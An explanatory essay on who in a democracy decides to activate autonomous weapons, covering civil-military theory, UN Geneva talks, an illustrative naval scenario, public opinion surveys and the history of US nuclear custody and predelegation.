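# Civilian control and military command over autonomous weapons: who decides when they are deployed

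## What is decided when an autonomous weapon is used, and by whom

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Democracies place armed force under civilian control, which means that elected leaders and the officials answerable to them, not military officers, have the final say over its use. This raises the question of whether the decision to activate such a weapon belongs to the head of government, a defence minister, parliament, or the commander on the spot.

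A weapon is autonomous because of what it does after launch. It need not look like a robot and, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, it need not use artificial intelligence. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People compiled the library, judged that active enemy radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be, but nobody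 chose the particular radar it hits.

Sensor readings and a general profile of the target trigger an autonomous weapon's strike. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains in a position paper.

Remotely piloted drones and decision-support software fall outside the definition, though both are often called autonomous weapons. A drone's operator may sit on another continent but still chooses the target and releases the weapon. Decision-support software sifts intelligence and recommends targets, which a person then accepts or rejects. That person may do so carelessly, which is a serious but different problem. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the people who launched it also falls outside the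 definition, however advanced its guidance.

The line between autonomous weapons and others is not clear-cut. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 put on record an understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous if the attackers give it a class of targets and leave it to find the members. This differs from a case where the attackers themselves have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The United States emphasizes function instead, and told the UN that the most important issue is that people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. The two tests give the same result for most weapons.

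### Five decisions

Between a government's choice to use force and a warhead going off there are at least five decisions. Their usual holders in a democracy are these:

| Decision | What it settles | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Political authorisation | That the country may use force in a given conflict or operation | The president, or the prime minister and cabinet; in some countries parliament must consent |
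| Approval for service | That the forces may develop and receive a type of weapon | The defence ministry, on the advice of officers, engineers and lawyers |
| Rules of engagement | When, where and against what the forces may use their weapons | Military staffs draft them, ministers or senior commanders approve them, and commanders lower down may tighten them |
| Activation | Switching on a particular weapon in a particular place for a particular time | The commander on the spot, or a crew under that commander's orders |
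| Engagement | Attacking a particular target | A pilot, gunner or operator, sometimes after asking a superior |

Civilians make most of the decisions at the top of the table, and officers make most of those at the bottom. The chain of command, along which orders pass, connects them. In the United States it runs from the president through the defence secretary to the combatant commanders, who direct forces from several services in a region or for a function. Most of what happens along the chain is delegation, in which a superior lets a subordinate make a decision without asking each time. A minister who lets a captain decide when to shoot keeps civilian control as long as the minister can narrow or withdraw that authority. Theorists of civil-military relations have long disagreed about how far down the chain civilians should intervene.

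The layers also overlap more than a table can show. Sari notes that in NATO's procedure for choosing targets, political guidance determines which sets of targets planners may consider, long before anyone looks at a particular bridge or battery. Approval for service likewise extends into later use. A Pentagon directive on autonomy, published with annotations by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), covers such weapons from design to use.

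Air defence uses a short form of rules of engagement called the weapons control status, which is a commander's standing order on how freely crews may fire. Under "hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "tight" they may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and under "free" at anything not identified as friendly. By changing the status, a commander can alter what dozens of crews will do within a minute, without choosing any targets. Each crew still has to decide to fire, unless its system is in an automatic mode.

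### The strait, twice

Suppose a hostile state has lined a narrow strait with radars and truck-mounted missile launchers and is threatening merchant ships. A democracy sends a naval task group carrying loitering munitions. The case is invented, and its figures are only illustrative.

In the first version, the munitions cannot attack until an operator marks a target. The cabinet has given political authorisation for the ships to use force to protect traffic. The defence ministry approved the munition for service three years ago, after trials and a legal review. The rules of engagement, signed by the defence minister, permit attacks on radars and launchers that threaten shipping and forbid attacks inside the port. On the fourth night a shore radar locks on to a tanker, and the task group's commander activates four munitions by having them launched and switched on. One sends back pictures of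 a launcher truck parked beside a filling station. The operator waits until the truck has driven clear, asks the commander and strikes. Another finds a long, tubular object on a lorry, which turns out to be drilling equipment, and the operator steers the munition away. Each munition requires a separate decision about engagement, and if a case looks delicate, the commander can call the ministry before anyone fires.

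If the task group instead has munitions like the Harpy, with a camera added to recognise launchers as well as radars, the cabinet's decision is the same and the rules of engagement differ by a few lines. The commander has eight munitions switched on at midnight over thirty kilometres of coast, for six hours. After that, no attack needs anyone's agreement. At ten past two a munition dives on a radar, and at twenty to four another dives on a truck. If the truck is beside a filling station, somebody had to foresee that before midnight and exclude the area. If the two governments agree a truce at three o'clock, somebody has to recall the munitions over a working radio link.

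Activation is the last human decision that an attack requires, though a person may still decide to recall the weapon. If the ship sends nothing, the attacks go ahead in the second version but not in the first. A veto can still be quite useful over six hours of slow circling, but it is much less useful against incoming missiles. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Singapore's delegate saying in Geneva that an air-defence crew may have only seconds, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully.

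In the second version, the operator's judgement over the filling station is split between the commander, who sets the area and the hours, whoever wrote the rules of engagement, and the engineers and officials who decided what the software should identify as a launcher and how certain a match must be.

The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or order an attack to take every feasible step to verify that its target is a military one. Lawyers disagree about how much of this they can do by the time an autonomous weapon is activated. On the ICRC's view, as Sari describes it, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. Sari objects that verification concerns a particular object. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still does not know whether what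 a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. That has to be checked after activation, when no human is choosing the targets.

Sari sees three ways to handle this assessment. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which slows it down and defeats its purpose. Its software can make the assessment, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or the weapon can break off whenever a case calls for more than it can do, which makes it less useful. If the ICRC is right, the person who activates the weapon bears nearly the whole legal burden. On Sari's view, much also depends on what the weapon can reliably do, which officials have to establish when they approve it for service.

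On either view, the operator no longer decides on each target separately, so the argument over who decides is about deployment, meaning activation and the orders that permit it. A government that let a captain decide on single shots may hesitate to let the same captain give an order that covers every radar on a coast until dawn. But it may also conclude that the captain knows that coast far better than any minister.

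### Three questions that get mixed up

Much public debate about "human control" or "keeping a human in the loop" concerns whether a human decides at all. Which human decides and who answers for the result are separate questions. The strait example shows that human control and civilian control can easily exist without each other. If the defence minister personally orders the midnight activation, civilian control is as tight as it could be, yet no person has looked at the truck. If a junior officer instead approves each strike on a screen, under a broad delegation that no minister has read closely, a human decides every time but civilians decide very little.

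Responsibility for an autonomous weapon's use is separate from the authority to order it. If a munition destroys a fishing village's weather radar, the commander may face a military inquiry over the activation, the minister may have to defend it in parliament, and the state may owe compensation, whichever of them gave the order. So a rule that someone must always be accountable does not establish whose permission a navy needs before using the weapon.

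### What the Geneva talks have agreed

The main international talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

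Digital Watch's earlier *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists, as a possible basis for consensus, the principle that human operators and commanders must apply the laws of war through a chain of responsible command and control. Under the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should operate the weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in good time. The experts provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed that point and, on the draft's phrase "chain of human command and control", stressed that such chains "will and must always be human".

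Delegations read this language differently. Greece wanted people to exercise judgement and control through an appropriate human chain of command. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it, without supervising it continuously. The ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, so long as people control its effects in the circumstances of the attack. They disagreed about how much a human must do and at what stage, but none of them disputed whether that human should be a minister or an officer.

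The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after late cuts. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had already cut back one paragraph in the draft of 3 September so that it would not risk "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control.

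After a week of talks that ended on 21 November, the treaty's parties gave the experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations refused "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

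That programme deals with weapons and leaves the division of authority inside each state unchanged. A president, a defence minister and a frigate captain all belong to a responsible human chain of command, so a state could assign activation to any of them and satisfy the draft's wording. The earlier chair's summary comes closest to naming an office when it mentions operators and commanders, but applying the law in an attack is different from having the authority to order one. A minister can reserve that authority and still rely on officers to carry out the legal checks. Russia's delegation told the preparatory meeting in September that states should choose the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves. The draft already leaves them free to decide the narrower matter of which official gives the order.

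## The arguments for civilian decision and for military judgement

Most writers on how far down the chain of command civilians should reach start from one of three American political scientists.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed that civilians set the aims of a war and leave officers to run it, and that officers stay out of politics in return. He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, whose expertise is the management of violence. He called this arrangement "objective control" and thought it safer than letting rival civilian groups compete for influence over the army. Civilians would keep the right to give any lawful order, but Huntington thought they would do harm by giving tactical ones. Under this arrangement, the task group's commander would decide on the midnight activation in the strait.

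Eliot Cohen attacked this view in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. All four questioned their generals closely and sometimes overruled them, and Cohen argues that they fought better wars as a result. He reasons that policy and operations can't be cleanly separated, because a war's political purpose affects even its details, and that generals often disagree among themselves. Cohen calls the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. A minister who followed Cohen would ask how the munition distinguishes a launcher from a drilling rig, and what happens if a truce is declared overnight. After hearing the answers, the minister might well leave the activation to the commander.

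Peter Feaver of Duke University began from a more practical problem: officers know things ministers do not and may want different things. In *Armed servants* (2003), Feaver treats the government as a principal and the armed forces as its agent, terms economists use for an employer and an employee. Feaver calls it "working" when officers do what the civilians want and "shirking" when they do something else, even if they put great effort into it. Obedience depends partly on how likely civilians are to catch and punish shirking.

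Feaver later applied the rival schools' advice to President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq. *The Right to Be Right* (2011) calls those who want civilians to defer to officers in wartime "professional supremacists" and their opponents "civilian supremacists". The main commanders advised against the extra troops, so a president who deferred to them would not have sent any. Feaver argues that a president who simply overrode them might have faced a revolt of the generals and lost political support at home. Bush did something in between. This is a single case, and Feaver had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, but it suggests that neither school's advice is a complete rule.

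### Consent, consequences and the right to be wrong

The simplest argument for civilian decision is based on consent. A state kills in the name of its citizens, so decisions about killing should rest with people voters can remove, such as ministers, and not with admirals. Nobody requires a civilian to decide on every rifle shot, so the argument also depends on the premise that switching on an autonomous weapon is closer to making policy than to firing a shot. The strait example gives that premise some support, because one order at midnight covers every radar and launcher along the coast until six.

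A defender of military judgement can answer that voters have consented to the commander's decisions by delegation. They chose the government, which appointed the commander, and the defence minister signed the rules of engagement. An artillery barrage also covers an area, and ministers do not approve each one. This is a good reply if the minister understood what they were signing. A minister who approved "attacks on radars and launchers" while picturing an operator at a screen has not agreed to let a machine find the targets.

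A second argument for civilian decision is that an attack can bring a neutral country into a war or wreck a truce, and weighing such consequences against a military gain is a politician's job. With an autonomous weapon, the politician has to do this before activation. German submarine policy in the First World War shows how serious the consequences can be. The American army colonel Ryan Bell (2025) recounts in *Navigating the Minefield* that Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915, drew back after the outcry over the liner Lusitania, and resumed in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war. The admirals had promised to starve Britain into peace within months, and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg gave way to them although he had long feared American intervention.

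Few activations carry that much risk. Brennan Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, warns that reserving release for the defence secretary or a combatant commander would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that forces seldom use. On this view, the level of authority should depend on the weapon and the theatre. American presidents have moved authority over drone strikes up to the White House and back down. But somebody has to sort the risky cases from the routine ones in advance, and that is partly a political judgement too.

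Feaver argues that civilians have "the right to be wrong", even when officers know better. If a general could overrule a minister whenever the minister was mistaken, the general would also decide who was mistaken, and ministers would have authority only when generals allowed it. Officers may therefore advise and warn, but must carry out a lawful order even if they think it foolish.

Civilians' right to be wrong means that they prevail when they disagree with the military, but it does not mean that they should make every decision themselves. A minister who has the right to set the munitions' search area may still be wise to leave it to someone who has studied the chart. Civilian supremacy also offers no protection against civilian leaders themselves. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that a narrow focus on civil-military relations hides dangers that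 come from new technological means of coercion rather than from the armed forces.

### What commanders know

Unlike most ministers, officers study the use of force for decades, and an amateur's order can waste a weapon or kill the wrong people. This argument for military judgement is somewhat weaker for autonomous weapons, because few officers have ever used one. Deveraux, who wants commanders to hold the authority, accepts that they cannot simply learn on the job or treat these weapons as another kind of artillery. The monograph proposes four "pillars" for building the expertise they need.

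One military school would be responsible for doctrine and training, and operators would earn a formal certification through coursework and simulated missions. Authority would rest on planning. If a trained and certified staff planned a lawful attack, their planning would count as the "appropriate" human judgement that Pentagon policy requires. A joint task force or a division might control the release of weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. Restrictions could ban attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Staffs would also work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. The commander would be accountable for unintended attacks. Investigators would report on them and add their findings to a shared database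 like the one for aviation mishaps.

These are Deveraux's own proposals, not Army policy. Civilians would write the general rules, but every headquarters Deveraux suggests for releasing the weapons is military. This roughly follows Huntington's division of authority between civilians and the military, with a training course added.

Commanders also claim local knowledge. They may know which fishing boats go out before dawn and which radar has been broken for a month. Armies use such knowledge through mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat the unequal spread of information between levels of command as an essential part of mission command, though others see it as a limitation. They propose using AI to condense field data as it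 goes up the chain of command and to distil guidance as it comes down.

The commander's advantage in local knowledge shrinks as a weapon's range and running time grow. A captain may know the harbour mouth well but know little about the far end of the coast, and five hours after the weapon is activated, much of what the captain knew at the start is out of date. Software that summarises the situation for a military headquarters could also summarise it for a ministry. Local knowledge is therefore a strong reason to let a commander activate a short-range weapon for twenty minutes, but a much weaker reason to let a commander activate one for a long search over distant ground.

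Unity of command, the principle that one person directs all the forces working on a task, is another reason to leave activation with the officer on the spot. If the captain controls the ships while officials in the capital control the munitions, a munition may circle through airspace that friendly helicopters are about to use. But in most democracies the defence minister is part of the chain of command, and a captain who needs permission to activate one kind of weapon still directs everything else. The danger comes from two people giving orders about the same weapon, so a rule that reserves activation to a minister must also specify who may recall the weapon.

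### Trusting commanders with machines

*Machines Under Command*, an article in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, proposes that commanders set the same weapons control statuses for autonomous weapons that they already set for their crews. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with few civilian ships about, an autonomous weapon could operate under "tight" or "free". In the middle of Tehran it would be on "hold", and a person would authorise each attack. The article argues that the objection that commanders cannot be trusted with this "proves too much", because they are already trusted to set the same statuses for soldiers, and civilians die when they get them wrong.

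A status does give a decision a named owner, but the argument leaves out the judgement soldiers use within the limits a commander sets. A gunner under "free" can still hold fire on noticing that the approaching boat is full of survivors. Trust in the commander has always depended partly on trust in people like that gunner. A machine has only its settings and software, and every copy shares their faults. Eight munitions running the same program might all mistake the same ice-cream van for a launcher, which eight gunners are unlikely to do.

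*Machines Under Command* partly addresses this by allowing the freest statuses only where targets are easy to tell apart. Someone still has to judge where that is. The Taiwan Strait, the article's easy case, is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes in peacetime, so how easy it is to tell targets apart there depends on how quickly merchant ships leave.

Officers also disagree among themselves. Bell wants controls to tighten as autonomy rises, and would require people to understand the situation, interpret what the system is doing, and be able to intervene. If communications fail, Bell would permit only limited autonomous responses under strict, preprogrammed conditions. Bell cites the submarine campaigns as evidence that vague principles do not restrain the use of a new weapon once a war is going badly. The United States supported the rules against unrestricted submarine warfare between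 the wars, then waged it against Japan.

### How much speed settles

The argument that war moves too fast for ministers holds when a ship must defend itself against a very fast missile. If the missile travels at 1.7 kilometres per second, about five times the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, it will hit in about 18 seconds. The crew must launch an interceptor well before then. A two-minute call to the ministry would take far too long, and the crew may not even have time to consult the captain.

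In the strait attack, by contrast, staffs have time to call the ministry, answer its questions and wait for it to call back. The munitions circle for six hours, 1,200 times as long as the missile's flight, and staffs plan such an operation over hours or days.

Even in the case of the missile, speed only prevents commanders from consulting a minister during the attack. The minister can decide a week earlier that ships in the strait may switch their defences to automatic if stated conditions arise, which is called predelegation. Civilians can therefore stay in charge of activation even when an attack is too fast for them to make the engagement decision.

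The harder cases lie in between. A mobile launcher may leave its shelter for only ten minutes, or the enemy may jam the task group's link to the capital. Deveraux lists poor communications among the circumstances that could justify using an autonomous weapon, but that is also when a commander is least able to ask permission. Ministers can authorise such attacks in advance, but they will know less than they would at the time of the attack. The gap between defence and attack may also narrow if both sides rely on machines that react to each other. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) treats keeping human control over a war fought at machine speed as a more fundamental problem than the current disputes over particular AI models.

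Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, whose supporters argued that the speed of the threat justified automation. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from one of its advisory panels, argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, or know in advance what the enemy's decoys would look like. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Ship and battlefield defences are much easier to test than a shield against a nuclear arsenal, though the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had been tested for years. When a crew has less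 time to intervene, more depends on the people who tested the system and set its limits.

### Whether civilians can see what they have delegated

Delegation preserves civilian control only if civilians can find out what officers do with it. Feaver's logic is easy to put into numbers. An officer gains something by departing from instructions and risks a penalty if civilians find out. Looking only at self-interest, departing pays when

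gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the minister has forbidden attacks inside the port, but the commander wants to destroy a radar there and secretly moves the munitions' boundary. Let the gain be 2 and the penalty 10, in arbitrary units.

| What civilians can see | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Obeying |
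| Opaque machine behaviour | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Departing |
| Full machine logs | 0.6 | 6 | 2 | Obeying |

The commander does better by obeying only if the chance of detection is above 0.2. If the machine is opaque, the ministry learns that a munition hit the port but cannot tell whether the commander moved the boundary, the software miscalculated the munition's position or the enemy interfered with its navigation, so the commander can blame the machine. At a detection chance of 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to make obeying the better choice. With full logs of who set the boundary and when, and what the sensor matched, any penalty above about 3.3 would be enough to do so.

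Detection deters a general only if civilians act on what they find. If they punish only half the departures they discover, perhaps because the general is popular, every expected penalty in the table halves. With ordinary reports the penalty falls to 1.5, and the general does better by departing from orders. With full logs it falls to 3, which is still enough to make obeying the better choice.

The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which sets out Feaver's theory, notes that the higher the cost of monitoring, the less intrusive it is likely to be. A machine can easily keep a log, but reading one takes skilled people. If only the armed forces employ such people, civilians must again rely on the officers' own account.

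The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the professional norms that lead many officers to obey without making such a calculation. Those norms may be weaker than they appear. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that senior officers support civilian control but have given little thought to how it works. The calculation still shows that autonomous weapons could either weaken or strengthen civilian control, depending on what they record and who can read it. Officials can decide much of this when they approve a weapon for service, years before anyone activates it.

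Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, expected the gap in knowledge to widen. In a 2018 article for the defence website War on the Rocks, *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Brooks argued that civilians in the Pentagon and Congress would need technical training to oversee the forces. They would struggle to challenge a military argument that rested on AI, and might suspect officers of using the technology as a pretext for policies the officers preferred. This would create new opportunities for shirking, as well as mistrust even when no shirking occurred.

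Brooks thought military advice would suffer too. In the second game of a 2016 match at the board game Go, the program AlphaGo made a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. AlphaGo won the game. If a general brings a president an equally baffling recommendation from a machine, it may be right, but the general can't explain why. The president might ignore the advice or ask another machine for a second opinion.

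Brooks also expected some decisions to move up the military chain of command. The commander of a carrier group might one day tell a system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the junior commanders who now coordinate its defence. Civilians would then have fewer commanders to watch, though each commander would control far more force.

Later writers have added that officers may not understand the machines either. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) reports that Elise Annett and James Giordano call military AI systems "epistemic actors" because the systems determine which data count and which options commanders see. *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), in the same journal, applies a similar idea to the companies whose systems states use to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions, though it does not claim that these companies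 replace commanders. If a supplier's software has already sorted the evidence, a commander may understand the result little better than a minister does. This weakens the argument that officers should decide because of their expertise, but it does not show that ministers would decide better.

Legislators have begun to respond. According to Annett and Giordano's original article for INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University, both the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill would require the Department of Defense to develop governance frameworks for AI and set up teams to oversee its models. Such teams could raise the chance of detection if they report to civilians who understand the reports.

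### What the public accepts

What voters think also matters to the argument from consent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three involved no lethal force, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

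The automatic defence system scored lowest in every country, but only in Britain did its average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. The researchers also asked whether people agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The averages for eight of the countries were:

| Country | Automatic lethal defence system is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
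|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The answers in the two columns seem to conflict. Spaniards agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, yet on average they rated a system that does so nearly 5 out of 7. Perhaps some took "control" to include switching the system on, or thought defence was different. Either way, the answers depend heavily on the wording, and a question about munitions that search for targets along a foreign coast might well have scored lower. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met stronger principled opposition.

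The averages also leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, a share that ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. People who gave no usable answer were more often older, female or less educated, and they tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy, so the published averages may overstate support. Among all respondents, the best predictor of support for military AI was belief that AI benefits society, followed by readiness to use military force.

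The survey shows that most of these publics do not reject autonomous defences outright, but not that they would consent to a particular deployment. It also does not show whom they would trust to decide, because none of the six questions was about who should authorise the use.

Surveys about civilian and military authority have found public support for deferring to the military, which is uncomfortable for supporters of civilian control. *Dangerous Deference* (Blagden, Krebs and Ralston, 2026) finds that many Britons think civilian leaders should defer to the military even on whether to use force. A survey of 913 Americans in June 2021, reported by War on the Rocks, found that deference to the military had grown over two decades. Americans' answers also vary with their own party and the president's. Republicans were more deferential than Democrats in 2013, under Barack Obama, but in 2019, under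 Donald Trump, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to let generals prevail over the president.

None of this refutes the argument from consent, which rests on voters' power to remove a government, not on their opinion of generals. But public deference makes it harder for a minister to discipline a popular commander. In Feaver's terms, it lowers the expected penalty for departing from instructions, even when the logs record exactly what happened.

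## Nuclear weapons: civilian custody, advance authority and locks

Punishing officers who exceed their instructions works only if the country survives what they did. American civilian leaders were unwilling to rely on punishment to control the atomic bomb, so at first they kept it out of military hands. As that became impractical, presidents gave commanders written instructions and then had coded locks put on the weapons.

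### Civilian custody, 1946 to 1959

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put US atomic bombs in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians. Congress had rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board and run the programme from day to day. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reports that supporters of the Act expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians. They also thought the constitution required so great a force to be controlled by civilians who answered directly to the president. The commission took over the army's stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. The president could still order it to hand weapons to the armed forces, and the services soon began asking for that.

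Custody meant counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the bombs. As CrimeReads points out, it was not quite the same as authority to use them. In 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, might authorise their use. That September President Harry Truman signed a policy paper reserving the decision to the president.

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed transferring custody of the bombs to the armed forces. He argued that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that skilled civilians who inspected them regularly could find ways to improve them. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the armed forces' atomic weapons organisation, made the military's case in May and June 1948. He argued that soldiers needed to have handled a bomb before they could rely on it in battle. He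 also appealed to unity of command, warning that a function with "two masters" invites failure.

After the Soviet blockade of Berlin began on 24 June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked for custody of the stockpile. Truman said publicly on 24 July that custody was a proper function of the civil authorities, and he refused the request in a letter that reached Forrestal on 6 August. He cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. He had also told Forrestal that the matter might be reopened after the autumn elections.

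Civilian custody weakened in practice before Truman formally gave it up. By 1950 soldiers were doing most of the work. One storage site had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel. After the Korean War broke out, Truman let the services store bombs overseas without their nuclear cores, which the commission kept in the United States. On 6 April 1951 he told the commission's chairman that a small number of cores would go to the military too, and they reached Guam in late June. At least one commissioner already considered civilian custody "an empty concept". In September 1952 Truman accepted that the Pentagon should hold the weapons stationed abroad, and as many at home as readiness required.

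President Dwight Eisenhower sent more cores to ships and overseas bases from June 1953, but in August 1955 he kept weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody even on military bases. The Pentagon complained that even a well-disguised civilian custodian aboard a warship could give away what the ship was carrying. From February 1957 military officers acted as the commission's custodians wherever such weapons were deployed, and on 26 February 1959 Eisenhower transferred custody of those weapons to the military as well. Only a central reserve remained with the commission, and the Pentagon history dates the final transfer of custody to 1966–67.

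The United States had about 13 bombs in the spring of 1947 and 12,305 by mid-1959. Civilian custody suited a few weapons kept at home, when a handover could take hours, but it was too slow for thousands on alert around the world. A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in the handover. Civilians had also stopped doing the work that had justified their custody. These were practical problems, and nobody had refuted Truman's argument of principle.

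### Always and never

Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks summarises it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Safeguards that serve one aim tend to undermine the other. If two officers must agree before a missile can fly, a deranged officer cannot launch it alone, but an enemy can prevent the launch by killing either one. Keeping a bomb's core in a separate building makes theft less useful but gives a surprise attack more time to succeed.

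Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third aim, that civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than ordinary ones. They call the three aims a "trilemma" because measures that strengthen civilian control can make either of the other two harder to achieve. For example, if only the president may order a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president.

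### Eisenhower's advance instructions

Predelegation was meant to remove that hope. The president writes down in advance which attacks would justify a nuclear response and gives these instructions to a few commanders, along with everything they need to issue a valid order. If an attack destroys Washington or cuts its communications, a commander who judges that the written conditions are met gives the order the president would presumably have given. The authority lapses once the commander can reach the president or a lawful successor.

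Eisenhower's first authorisation, in April 1956, allowed the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States. A broader authorisation followed on 22 May 1957. A February 1957 draft, preserved in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), would have limited commanders to the number and size of weapons and the military targets that were necessary, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

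Turning the authorisation into detailed instructions took until the end of the decade. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows how closely Eisenhower supervised the drafting. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. In November 1959 he asked for each commander to be briefed personally, so that they would all understand the wording the same way. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

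The conditions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad, but not minor clashes. Although a president had edited the instruction line by line, it did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun West Germany with tanks, the general commanding American forces in Europe could therefore have decided to use nuclear weapons first.

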